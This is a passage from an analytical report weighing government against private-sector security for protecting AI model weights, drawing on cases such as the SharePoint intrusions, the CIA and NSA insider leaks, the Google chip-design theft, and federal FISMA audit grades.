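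Eye Security, a Dutch security company, raised the alarm after software on a customer's server alerted its analysts to a suspicious file on the evening of July 18. They first suspected a stolen password, but then saw that the request appeared to come from the page people reach after signing out, which made no sense for someone who had logged in. Eye Security's *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025) describes how the company scanned more than 23,000 servers, found over 400 that hackers had broken into, and contacted victims and national response teams. Dutch volunteers joined in the next day, according to DIVD's *Sharepoint Mass-Exploitation (ToolShell) through CVE-2025-53770* (2025).

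Microsoft later traced the first known attempts to July 7, 12 days before Eye Security raised a public alarm on July 19. The Energy Department has not said when it noticed its own intrusion, so the time it took to detect the attackers cannot be compared with a company's.

Blame for the nuclear agency's break-in is harder to assign. Researchers had demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in May, and Microsoft released a fix on July 8. Pearson reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft knew of SharePoint security flaw but failed to effectively patch it*, that Microsoft admitted this fix did not work and that it had since released others that did. But Eye Security corrected its first account on July 29, saying the July 8 fix should have stopped the attacks it had seen. Both statements can be true if the fix blocked the original attack but not variations on it.

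If the hackers used the original attack against the nuclear agency, the agency had failed to install a ten-day-old fix on at least one server. If they used a variation, Microsoft was mostly to blame. The Energy Department called the flaw a zero-day, which fits the second explanation, but Eye Security had at first called it that too.

The SharePoint attacks also make the 2023 email theft look like a weaker argument against the cloud. In 2025 Microsoft's cloud customers were safe from flaws that exposed organisations running their own servers. In 2023 the stolen key worked on Microsoft's online email but not on servers that customers ran themselves. A large provider can spare thousands of customers the work of installing fixes, but one mistake at the provider can expose them all. A developer that keeps its weights in a rented data centre takes on both the benefit and the risk.

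### How long intruders usually stay

Statistics covering many intrusions depend less on luck than these individual cases do. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the attacks that the company, now part of Google, investigated in 2025. The median dwell time, which is how long attackers were present before being detected, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Intrusions involving Brickstorm, malware that hides on equipment where ordinary security software can't run, lasted 393 days on average.

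The espionage median is the relevant one for model weights. The shorter overall median includes many criminal attacks, and criminals who want a ransom have to announce themselves. The median espionage intrusion lasts more than three times as long as the 35 days the thief needed to copy a model's weights in the invented example earlier.

When an intrusion lasts a long time, the logs that recorded the break-in may also be deleted before anyone looks for it. Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. The median espionage intrusion lasts longer than that, so more than half of espionage victims with such a policy would have lost the record of the original break-in before they began looking. Prompt patching also helps less than it used to. Mandiant estimates that hackers now begin using a flaw an average of about a week before its fix comes out.

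Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the cases, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers did in 14%. A state thief would stay silent, so it makes sense to exclude the cases where the attackers told the victim. Outsiders told the victim in about 40% of the remaining cases. Even organisations that can afford a leading investigator often learn of a break-in from somebody else.

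These numbers come from Mandiant's own investigations, so they leave out organisations that handled an attack themselves or hired another firm. Google and the NSA both have large security teams, so they may rarely appear. The sample also excludes undetected intrusions, which probably makes espionage look shorter than it is. The headline figures combine agencies with companies, so they show that slow detection is common but not which side is slower.

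### What each side can see

A company can see what happens on its own machines and, if it sells security software or cloud services, on its customers' machines too. In the 2023 email theft, only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, because the forged tokens left traces in its records. CISA tried to recreate the attack but couldn't forge a token without the key. In the SharePoint case, the first alert came from commercial software on a customer's server.

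An agency can use legal powers and espionage to investigate an attacker. Five days after the State Department raised the alarm in 2023, the government used legal process to get a copy of a server that the hackers had rented from an American company. The copy showed that the hackers had entered another State Department account. Microsoft could see connections from that server but had no right to demand its contents.

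Intercepting foreign communications can reveal an attack even earlier, though the public rarely hears about it. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group, and had warned the Americans in 2014 that the group was attacking the State Department. American officials later blamed the same group for the SolarWinds attack, but the Dutch had reportedly lost their access by then. This kind of intelligence can be better than anything in a company's logs, but it isn't always available when a defender needs it.

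Hackers can also exploit the gap between what the government and companies can each see. Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser who led the response to SolarWinds, said the hackers launched the attack from inside the United States, which made it harder for the government to observe. The NSA is not allowed to monitor American networks freely, and a victim sees only an ordinary connection from a nearby computer. The company that rents out the server is better placed to notice the attack. At a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing that Amazon declined to attend, Senator Marco Rubio said the hackers had used Amazon's infrastructure for part of the operation.

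### Warnings in both directions

During the 2023 email theft, Microsoft and the government each gave the other a well-documented warning. The State Department told Microsoft on June 16 that something was wrong, and Microsoft told the Commerce Department on June 23 that hackers had been reading the department's email. The State Department's warning made Microsoft safer, so it is some evidence for the assistance claim. But the State Department was a customer reading its own logs, and a private customer with the same licence and equally good analysts could have sent the same warning.

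A better example of the help advocates have in mind came in late 2020, when the NSA told VMware, a software company, about a flaw in its products. VMware released a fix in early December, and days later the NSA announced that Russian state hackers were already using the flaw. The agency didn't explain how it knew. In January 2025 Jen Easterly, then the head of CISA, said that its staff had found Chinese hackers on federal networks before anyone understood the wider campaign, and that this had helped investigators discover the Salt Typhoon attacks on telephone companies.

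The NSA was also slow to warn Microsoft about a flaw in Windows. According to press reports, it used the flaw for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool. Many organisations still hadn't installed the fix when WannaCry struck that May.

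Companies also withhold information about attacks. In 2023 Microsoft delayed contacting CISA until it could confirm more details, and CISA eventually approached Microsoft. Mandia told Congress that fear of lawsuits and bad publicity discourages companies from sharing information. His company, FireEye, also had commercial reasons. It told senators that it normally shared intelligence with the government through a paid subscription, although it might notify agencies directly about a major incident. FireEye had no legal duty to announce the 2020 break-in, and the SolarWinds campaign might have continued for much longer if it had stayed silent.

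The recipient of a warning also has to believe it. In 2023 some of the people Microsoft notified thought its messages were spam and ignored them, so the FBI arranged for officials to contact every account owner it had identified. An engineer at an AI company might likewise take a visit from an FBI agent more seriously than an automated email.

Sharing warnings widely also creates a risk of leaks. Microsoft tells selected security companies about some flaws up to two weeks before it releases the fixes, so that they can prepare. SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* reports that Dustin Childs, of the security company Trend Micro, believes someone in this programme leaked the SharePoint flaws. His main evidence is that the attacks began the day before the fix came out. This is suggestive but far from proof, because the hackers could have discovered the flaws themselves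 after the contest in May. Microsoft nevertheless restricted some Chinese companies' access to the programme that August. An agency that warns several AI developers about a weakness they share would face the same risk, because a spy at any one of them could learn how to attack the others.

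## Thefts by insiders and spying on staff

Spy agencies' hacking tools are the closest thing governments have to model weights, and the staff who build and use these tools access them every day. The CIA and the NSA have both lost large collections of them. Companies have lost fewer secrets to their own employees, as far as the public knows, but they also have less obligation to report such losses.

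### The CIA's hacking tools

On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools it called Vault 7. According to Fortune (2024), the documents described how the agency broke into Apple and Android phones and tried to turn internet-connected televisions into listening devices. They came from DevLAN, a closed network where CIA programmers wrote and stored the tools.

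A jury later found that the thief was Joshua Schulte, one of those programmers and for a time an administrator of one of the servers. The Justice Department said managers moved him to another branch in March 2016 after disputes with a colleague, and that in April he used his administrator powers to regain control of a project he had lost. The managers then revoked those powers, but according to prosecutors, he had secretly left an administrator session open. They said he used it on April 20 to copy backups of the whole tool archive and delete logs of his activity.

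The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimated that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. The range is so wide because the CIA kept such poor records of what users did on its DevLAN network. The agency didn't notice the theft for almost 11 months, until WikiLeaks made its announcement.

The task force also found that users shared administrator passwords, that nothing effective stopped them from copying files to removable drives, and that old data stayed available to them indefinitely. The agency hadn't divided most of its sensitive tools into compartments, so someone who needed one tool could often reach many others. DevLAN had nevertheless met all the CIA's security requirements at the time. The agency's main office network had much better monitoring, but individual teams could run specialised systems under their own rules to work faster.

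The task force called daily security "woefully lax" and blamed a culture that often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security. Critics say much the same about AI companies, but usually blame commercial competition. The CIA has no commercial competitors, so the pressure to finish urgent work can apparently weaken security even without a profit motive.

The task force's most worrying conclusion was that if the thief had worked for a foreign state instead of giving the files to WikiLeaks, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It said the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's specialised systems. *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Sen. Ron Wyden's office, notes that the law exempts intelligence agencies from the baseline security requirements that other federal agencies must meet. Congress had expected the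 spy agencies to exceed those requirements voluntarily, and Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the exemption a mistake.

The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have the final versions of the tools, which were in a better protected folder called Gold. WikiLeaks had published older versions, although the newer ones in Gold would have been easier to use, and the folder's size, several terabytes, made it harder to copy out. This is mildly encouraging for AI companies, because the weights of a leading model are also a very large file. But size wouldn't much hinder someone with a portable drive and an unguarded port, and if the thief really took 34 terabytes, that was several times the size of the folder.

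Poor controls also complicated the prosecution. According to ITPro's *CIA Vault 7 leak blamed on "woefully lax" attitude to cyber security*, Schulte's lawyers argued that hundreds of employees or contractors might have had access to the same information. A first jury couldn't agree on the main charges in 2020, but a second convicted him in 2022. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, mostly for the leak and partly for possessing images of child sexual abuse.

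### The NSA's tools and documents

It is less clear that an insider stole the NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers published, because nobody has publicly established how the group got them. Reuters reported in September 2016 that investigators were examining whether an NSA operator had left the tools on a remote computer about three years earlier. The operator reportedly admitted the mistake soon afterwards. The agency then watched for signs that anyone else was using the tools and, seeing none, did not warn the makers of the products that the tools attacked. If this account is right, the NSA knew it had lost control of the tools years before the public did.

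At least two people with security clearances took NSA hacking material home during the same period. Nghia Pho, a developer in the agency's hacking unit, did so from 2010 to 2015 and was sentenced to five and a half years in prison. According to press reports, Russian hackers got the files through his home computer's antivirus software, made by the Russian company Kaspersky, and Israeli intelligence discovered this and told the Americans. Kaspersky denied helping the Russian government and said its software had collected the files because it recognised them as malware.

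Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, took secret material home for about 20 years before the FBI arrested him in August 2016. Investigators found up to 50 terabytes of data, along with paper documents. The Washington Post reported that he had taken more than three-quarters of the NSA hacking unit's tools. Prosecutors never showed that he gave anything to anyone. In 2019, a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. Politico reported that Kaspersky provided the tip that led to him, after receiving strange Twitter messages from an account linked to him. The government has never publicly blamed him for the Shadow Brokers leak.

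Edward Snowden took documents rather than tools. The House Intelligence Committee said in 2016 that he began removing them in the summer of 2012 and took about 1.5 million, although Snowden disputes much of the committee's account. The NSA learned what he had done around June 2013, when newspapers began publishing the documents. Snowden says he wanted to expose illegal surveillance, and in 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that one of the programmes he revealed was illegal. Checks on debts and foreign contacts are unlikely to identify someone who will later decide that their employer is doing wrong. An AI company could also employ someone who comes to think it reckless.

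Jack Teixeira's case is the clearest failure of supervision. He maintained computer systems as an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, and in early 2022 he began sharing secret intelligence in chat groups on Discord. The documents spread to other sites, but the government didn't react publicly until the press reported on them in April 2023. An Air Force investigation found that colleagues had caught him taking notes on intelligence in September 2022. His supervisors told him to stop, later caught him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job again, and didn't properly report it to security officials. He received a 15-year sentence in 2024.

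### The theft of Google's AI chip designs

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The documents covered the chips and software Google uses to run large AI models in its data centres. Prosecutors said he copied text into a note-taking program on his work laptop before uploading it, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

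Google's access checks could do little about this, because Ding was using his own account and an approved laptop. In early December 2023, Google noticed a newer set of uploads. Ding said he had uploaded the files as a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted them. At the end of that month, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese AI company, Google searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads. The first was about 19 months old. Prosecutors also said another employee had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China, so that he would appear to be at work.

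Unlike the CIA, Google had kept the records it needed to reconstruct the theft. But it failed to act on them for more than a year, and then did so partly because the thief advertised his new company.

A jury took three hours to convict Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported in January. The judge later set aside the espionage verdicts because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to Business Today (2026), but the trade-secret convictions stood. On September 1, 2026, the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution.

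This prison sentence weakens the argument in Situational Awareness that government help is useful because the state can threaten leakers with prison. Martin got nine years for keeping files, though prosecutors never showed that he had shared them. The law punishes the loss of defence secrets more heavily than the theft of a company's property, and Ding's prosecutors had to prove a link to a foreign government to get the more serious convictions. But Congress could give model weights stronger legal protection without putting them in an agency's custody.

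A second Google case shows how an employee could get around controls on files. In February 2026 the Justice Department charged three engineers with taking secrets about phone processors from Google and other companies and sending some to Iran. It alleged that after Google noticed one of them moving files and cut off her access, she photographed the screen of another company's computer. An employee could easily photograph a page describing how to train a model, though not the model's weights.

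### Cases at the AI developers

The AI developer xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The company said in the lawsuit that it found the copying within a few weeks by reviewing its logs, and that Li admitted taking files. If so, xAI discovered the copying faster than Google discovered Ding's uploads. Li was allegedly leaving for an American rival, so the case is evidence about how easily an employee can take files, not about foreign spying.

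Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that on September 30, 2026, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. OpenAI said it used its own models to study the device and identify an engineer who had planted it a few days earlier. It fired him and told the FBI, which arrested him on October 9. Prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations.

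The room had no camera when the device was placed there, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed the engineer near the room about six times in September. He did not have permission to use it. Prosecutors haven't said what he planned to do with the recordings, and he has not had a trial. He is a Saudi national, but no public evidence links the device to any government. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, code or customer data.

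OpenAI probably handled this incident well. It found the device within days and called the FBI, unlike in 2023, when it did not disclose a hacker's theft from an internal forum. The FBI could search for evidence and make an arrest, which OpenAI couldn't. The incident supports the assistance claim fairly well, and the FBI could help without any agency being given a copy of a model.

Foreign services may also try to place their own people in a company. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more to try. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic also warned in the filing of state-backed actors putting pressure on staff after they join. Both large developers have hired former intelligence officers to help with such threats. Constantin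 also mentions that prosecutors have charged a Russian with stalking employees of Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments. Guards and file controls at an office do little to protect employees from stalking outside work.

### The Nvidia affair

On October 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that a Chinese spy plot had targeted Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips companies use to train AI models. American intelligence officials believed that an executive linked to Megaspeed, a data centre company and Nvidia customer, had been passing information to Beijing. Megaspeed was also suspected of steering Nvidia's chips to China, according to *AI and spies* (2026). Huang acknowledged an affair, and Nvidia's board opened an investigation.

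China's government called the spying allegations baseless, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Huang resigned on November 12, but 11 days later the board voted unanimously to bring him back. President Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

No public evidence shows that any Nvidia secret reached China through this relationship. In a written statement to Congress on December 1, Huang said he didn't believe he had given the executive sensitive information. CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026) reported that the leading Republicans on the two House committees that questioned him were not satisfied. The case is therefore weak evidence about how well Nvidia keeps secrets.

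It is more useful as evidence about government warnings. *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huang said he had never received a "defensive intelligence briefing" about the executive. The government uses that term for warning someone that a foreign service may be targeting them. If the newspaper's account and Huang's are both right, officials suspected a spy was close to Huang and did not warn him.

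Huang had an obvious interest in saying that nobody warned him. Officials may have had a good reason to stay silent, such as protecting a source or watching what the executive would do next. But an AI company can't count on a warning if the agency learns more by keeping quiet. Other companies seem to have similar complaints. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, while some executives find the help one-sided.

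Nvidia's share price fell by as much as 8% after the board announced its investigation, wiping out about $300 billion in market value. A spy scandal can therefore be very expensive for shareholders even when nobody has proved that a secret leaked, which complicates the argument that companies have little financial reason to care about espionage. But investors were probably worried about losing Huang as well as about spying, so the fall doesn't show how they would react if a company lost its weights.

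### Comparing the cases

The times in this table run from the first known copying, or in OpenAI's case from when the device was planted, to when the organisation that owned the secrets discovered it.

| Case | Vetting | Amount taken | Who noticed | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA tools, Schulte | Clearance | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | WikiLeaks revealed it | Almost 11 months |
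| NSA tools, Shadow Brokers | Unknown | Several sets of hacking tools | Unknown; the group revealed it to the public | Unknown |
| NSA files, Pho | Clearance | Not public | Reportedly Israeli intelligence | Up to about 5 years |
| NSA documents, Snowden | Clearance | About 1.5 million documents, by a disputed official estimate | Newspapers revealed it | Up to about 11 months |
| NSA files, Martin | Clearance | Up to 50 terabytes | Reportedly Kaspersky | About 20 years |
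| Military intelligence, Teixeira | Clearance | Hundreds of documents | Internet users and the press | About 14 months |
| Google designs, Ding | Company checks | More than 2,000 pages | Google, after learning of his talk in Beijing | About 19 months |
| xAI files, Li (alleged) | Company checks | Not clear | xAI | A few weeks |
| OpenAI listening device (alleged) | Company checks | No known files | OpenAI | A few days |

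The companies found their own losses more often than the agencies did, and usually sooner. The difference is probably smaller than it looks. The two quickest discoveries date from 2025 and 2026, while most of the government thefts began before 2017, when monitoring software was less advanced. Companies also choose which cases to take to court, and they are more likely to sue when they caught the person quickly and have good records, so thefts that went unnoticed for years are less likely to become public.

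The government cases have their own bias. Schulte, Snowden and Teixeira all gave secrets to people who published them, so their employers were bound to find out eventually. A spy who quietly passes files to a foreign service creates no such public evidence, so espionage could typically take much longer to discover than these leaks did, at both agencies and companies.

### Whether clearances prevent thefts

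Some advocates of government involvement expect clearances to solve much of the insider problem. A clearance investigation covers a person's past, finances and foreign contacts, and all five people in the table who are known to have taken government secrets had passed one. People without clearances aren't normally allowed near classified files, so almost any insider who steals such files will have a clearance, whether the system stops 5% of potential thieves or 95%. The five cases therefore don't prove that clearances don't work, though critics sometimes treat them as proof.

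The details of the cases are better evidence. Schulte's worst disputes at work came after the CIA had cleared him. The task force found that the agency had failed to act on warning signs in a coordinated way, partly because its medical, personnel and security offices didn't share what they knew. The agency's frequent security reviews of people with special computer privileges also left out the administrators of systems like DevLAN. Teixeira's colleagues saw the warning signs. In both cases, supervision after the clearance would probably have helped more than a stricter investigation before it.

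Defenders of clearances reply that prevented thefts leave no public record. A foreign intelligence service may not send an applicant who would have to take a lie detector test, and agencies don't announce that they have rejected a suspected spy. This is a fair point, so we can't judge from the famous cases how often clearances fail. But companies can say the same about applicants they reject, so it doesn't show that government vetting is better. Testing that would require comparing theft rates among similar employees with and without clearances, and no such comparison is public.

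Agencies have sometimes caught an insider quickly. Jareh Dalke worked at the NSA for less than a month in 2022, then tried to sell secrets to Russia through a contact who was an undercover FBI agent. The FBI arrested him within about three months of his leaving the NSA, and he was sentenced to nearly 22 years in prison. He had told the agent that he owed $237,000, the kind of problem that vetting is supposed to find. Counterintelligence work caught him after the clearance process had failed, and a company could not lawfully have run the whole operation by itself.

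Limiting how many people can access a model's weights may matter more than vetting them carefully. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 employees can copy a model and each has an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is about 9.5%. Vetting that halves each person's risk cuts this to about 4.9%. Cutting the group to 20 people, without better vetting, reduces it to about 1%. Doing both reduces it to about 0.5%.

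The calculation is too optimistic if a state makes the company a priority, because the state's spies will look for the one person in 20 whom they can bribe or threaten. Better vetting might then help more, because it could remove that person. But a company can shrink the group immediately and without the government's permission, and the CIA's failure to compartmentalize its tools shows that agencies don't always do so.

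### Know-how that leaves with people

These limits on copying files don't stop an employee from remembering how a model works. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its report on weights, identified 44 ways in which the techniques behind AI models could leak. The participants RAND consulted thought that human spying and weaknesses in staff and procedures were highly feasible routes for attackers at every skill level, including amateurs. A researcher can also give away an important idea without being dishonest, by talking at a conference or over dinner.

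These ideas are very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who learned a year's worth of new techniques could match an older result with just over a third of the computing. The techniques could also improve the rival's next model, whereas stealing a model's weights provides only that model.

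Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe protections that rely mainly on dividing up knowledge so that few people understand a whole method. They leave each organisation to judge whether the protection outweighs its drawbacks. Some companies have started to divide up their buildings in a similar way. Constantin reports that other Meta employees can't enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Stronger protection would include limits on researchers' travel and communication, and would slow research.

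Employees can also legally take know-how to a new employer. In 2025 Meta hired several leading researchers from OpenAI. California, where many AI companies are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. A company can sue over particular trade secrets, but a former researcher will still remember which approaches failed, and that knowledge may save a rival months of work.

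Agencies have the same problem, although they have more control over former staff, who must usually keep classified information secret for life. Reuters reported in 2019 that former NSA employees had worked on a hacking programme for the United Arab Emirates, whose targets included activists and some Americans. In 2021 three former members of the American intelligence community or armed forces agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to settle charges over similar work. Prosecutors charged them over hacking and the export of military services without a licence, but did not accuse them of taking secret files from an agency.

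## Audits and simulated attacks

The CIA's DevLAN network met all the agency's security requirements when an employee copied its hacking tools in 2016, so passing an inspection doesn't prove an asset is safe. Inspections and simulated attacks are still useful evidence because they can reveal a weakness before a real thief uses it.

Auditors check whether an organisation has the protections it is supposed to have and whether staff use them. They can cover a whole department, but they usually have to assume that the required protections are the right ones. A red team tries to break in. Success shows that at least one route was open, but failure may mean that the defences are good or that the testers lacked the skill, time or permission to try the best route.

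### How federal agencies get their grades

American agencies get a security grade every year under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. Each agency's inspector general, a watchdog independent of the managers under review, assesses the agency or hires an accounting firm to do it. For the 2025 financial year, assessors used 25 measures covering governance, risk identification, protection, detection, response and recovery.

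Each measure gets one of five levels. For software updates, the levels would look roughly like this:

1. **Ad hoc:** staff install updates when they think of it.
2. **Defined:** the agency has a written policy on updates.
3. **Consistently implemented:** staff follow the policy throughout the agency.
4. **Managed and measurable:** managers also track how quickly updates go in and act on the figures.
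5. **Optimized:** the agency has automated most of the work and keeps improving it.

According to HHS OIG, the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services, an agency needs at least Level 4 to count as "effective". The grade is easy to misread. An agency that installs every update on time but keeps no figures could be rated Level 3, and so "not effective", even though attackers would find few old flaws to exploit. Another agency could reach Level 4 even if the things it measures carefully are the wrong ones.

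FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation 'Mostly Ineffective'* reports complaints from agencies and inspectors general that some of the measures aren't useful. GAO recommended that the White House budget office, which oversees the grading, work with others to improve the measures.

### The newest federal grades

GAO counted 18 of 23 civilian agencies as "not effective" in the 2021 financial year and 15, or nearly two-thirds, in 2022. Those figures are four years old, so the reports on individual agencies are a better guide to the present.

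The table gives results for the 2025 financial year. They come from HHS OIG, from FedScoop and MeriTalk on Veterans Affairs, from FedScoop on the Small Business Administration, and from EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026).

| Agency | Finding |
|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | "Not effective" for the sixth year running, with Level 3 on the core measures and Level 1 on the supplementary ones |
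| Veterans Affairs | Not in compliance with the law; the department disputes the findings |
| Small Business Administration | Below the federal baseline in nine of ten areas, but at the top level in responding to incidents |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Level 4 on 19 of the 25 measures |

The repeated findings are more worrying than the grades, because an organisation that knows about its weaknesses for years without fixing them would be a poor place to keep a copy of a model's weights. The firm that audits Veterans Affairs wrote that it still saw weaknesses "similar in type and risk level" to those of earlier years, and MeriTalk notes that the firm had made much the same complaint in 2019. SBA OIG's *Report 26-10* (2026) found that the Small Business Administration had got worse in three areas, including its control over who can log in to what. The agency also had 13 unresolved recommendations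 from earlier evaluations.

GAO also published a review on November 18, 2026, of how agencies were adopting zero trust, the approach Google uses in BeyondCorp. GAO's *Information Security* lists 40 open recommendations from that review. For example, GAO wants the Department of Agriculture to finish identifying who and what operates on its systems, and the Commerce Department to write down who is responsible for its zero trust work. These are early steps, though the White House told agencies in 2022 to adopt zero trust.

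Many of these recommendations concern paperwork, and missing paperwork is only weak evidence that hackers could get in. But the Commerce Department's defences matter even if it never holds any model weights, because Nevo's plan would have the department map AI companies' supply chains.

In June 2026 GAO reported on how selected agencies protect data in the cloud. Some didn't fully monitor their security controls, and some hadn't documented how they would respond to or recover from an incident. GAO made 12 recommendations to the State Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration. The State Department's own analysts noticed Chinese hackers in Microsoft's email service in 2023, so a department can have very good analysts and still have gaps in its procedures.

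### Defence and energy

The grades for civilian agencies are a poor guide to security at the agencies most likely to help protect model weights. GAO left the Defense Department out of its analysis of performance data because the department classifies that information.

The Pentagon's inspector general, now called DoW OIG because the department also calls itself the Department of War, publishes some of its findings. *The DoW's FY 2025 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), a July notice about recommendations on the department's compliance, cautions that the results do not fully represent the department's overall rating. In June, DoW OIG (2026) summarised the lessons of its earlier reports on finding and fixing software flaws. The markings on the title page restrict the report to federal employees and contractors. The public therefore can't tell whether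 the Pentagon would get a better grade than the health department.

Nevo uses the Energy Department's national laboratories as the model for a secure data centre. ExecutiveGov reports that the accounting firm KPMG examined the department's cybersecurity and IT management, identified eight areas for improvement and made 11 recommendations. Veterans Affairs received 19 recommendations from its own auditors. These counts don't show which department is safer, because they depend heavily on which systems the auditors examined and how they grouped their findings.

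### Outside ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

Frontier developers have no inspector general. The closest thing to a public grade for OpenAI and Anthropic is in security reviews that the Financial Times described on December 4, 2026. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3, which is too low to keep out a leading state's hackers.

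Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. Anne Neuberger, who led the White House response to SolarWinds, said the companies' spending on security didn't match what they say about the dangers of their models. She thought that they could do much more and that the government should require them to.

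Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable because the lack of access makes the rating less certain, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low. An outside assessor can easily miss an undisclosed protection, and just as easily miss a badly configured server or a forgotten copy of the weights.

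Anthropic's risk report from August 2026 supports the rating. Faisal writes that the company described its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 as not good enough. It listed sophisticated insiders, and states that combine new zero-days into a single attack, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. RAND expects a company at SL3 to deal with insiders, so Anthropic may fall short of that level by its own description, though it may have had more capable insiders in mind than RAND did.

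Anthropic's admission that its security is inadequate is better evidence than the anonymous accounts, because a company has little to gain from admitting this. Anthropic also said that no other frontier developer had adequate security. That claim is less persuasive, because Anthropic can't inspect its rivals and looks better if they have the same problem.

Gladstone AI's investigators had the inside access that RAND lacked. TIME reported in April 2025 that they had visited a large company's data centre with former special forces soldiers who specialised in spying, and had spoken to a former OpenAI researcher who described two serious weaknesses. Staff had reported one of them on the company's internal chat system, but it remained unfixed for months. OpenAI replied that the claims seemed outdated and did not reflect its current security. If the researcher was right, OpenAI, like Veterans Affairs,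 left a known weakness unfixed. The public version of Gladstone's report omits details of the weaknesses, so outsiders can't judge how serious they were.

The federal grade "not effective" cannot be compared directly with RAND's "just below SL3", because the two scales measure different things. RAND's levels describe which attackers a system could stop. The federal grades describe how well an agency manages its security programme, so an agency with a good grade could still be at almost any level on RAND's scale. A direct comparison would require rating agencies on RAND's scale or AI companies on the federal measures, and nobody appears to have published either kind of rating.

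### What each side has to publish

Inspectors general normally have to post their reports online, except for legally protected material, so anyone can learn that the health department has failed six years in a row. No American law makes a frontier developer publish a comparable grade or the results of a simulated attack. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but each company writes its own description.

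Companies hire accounting firms to check their security controls, mainly to reassure business customers. The company picks the firm and helps decide which systems the firm examines. It usually shows the full report only to customers who promise to keep it confidential. A company that did badly could therefore fix the problem, or ignore it, without the public knowing.

Inspectors general are not completely safe from political pressure. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including those for the defence, health and veterans departments. The published grades have stayed harsh since then, which suggests that assessors have not become more lenient. Private accounting firms did much of the assessment work, which may have helped keep the grades strict.

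Publishing failures should give agencies a stronger reason to improve, because members of Congress and journalists can ask about them. However, the health department's six failures suggest that this pressure improves security slowly, if at all.

### Simulated attacks on agencies

Some audits include attempts to break in. NARA OIG's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Identified During the Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 FISMA Audit*, for example, is an alert that followed tests of the National Archives' internal network. But a short test during an audit is much easier to withstand than a long attack by people trying to stay hidden.

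CISA's red team carried out that kind of attack on a civilian agency in early 2023. The testers imitated a hostile state, and the agency's defenders did not know about the exercise in advance. CISA published the results in July 2024 without naming the agency. The testers stayed inside undetected for about five months, until the exercise moved to a stage in which they worked openly with the defenders. The testers gained full control of the agency's main office network and reached its most sensitive systems. They also got into an outside organisation through its systems' trusted connection to the agency's.

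The agency missed a good chance to discover them. Early in the exercise, CISA told a few officials who knew about the test that one server lacked an important update. The agency took more than two weeks to install it, and then did not properly investigate whether anyone had already used the flaw. CISA blamed poor logs, bureaucratic procedures, teams that worked separately, and a habit of looking only for known attacks, as EINSTEIN did.

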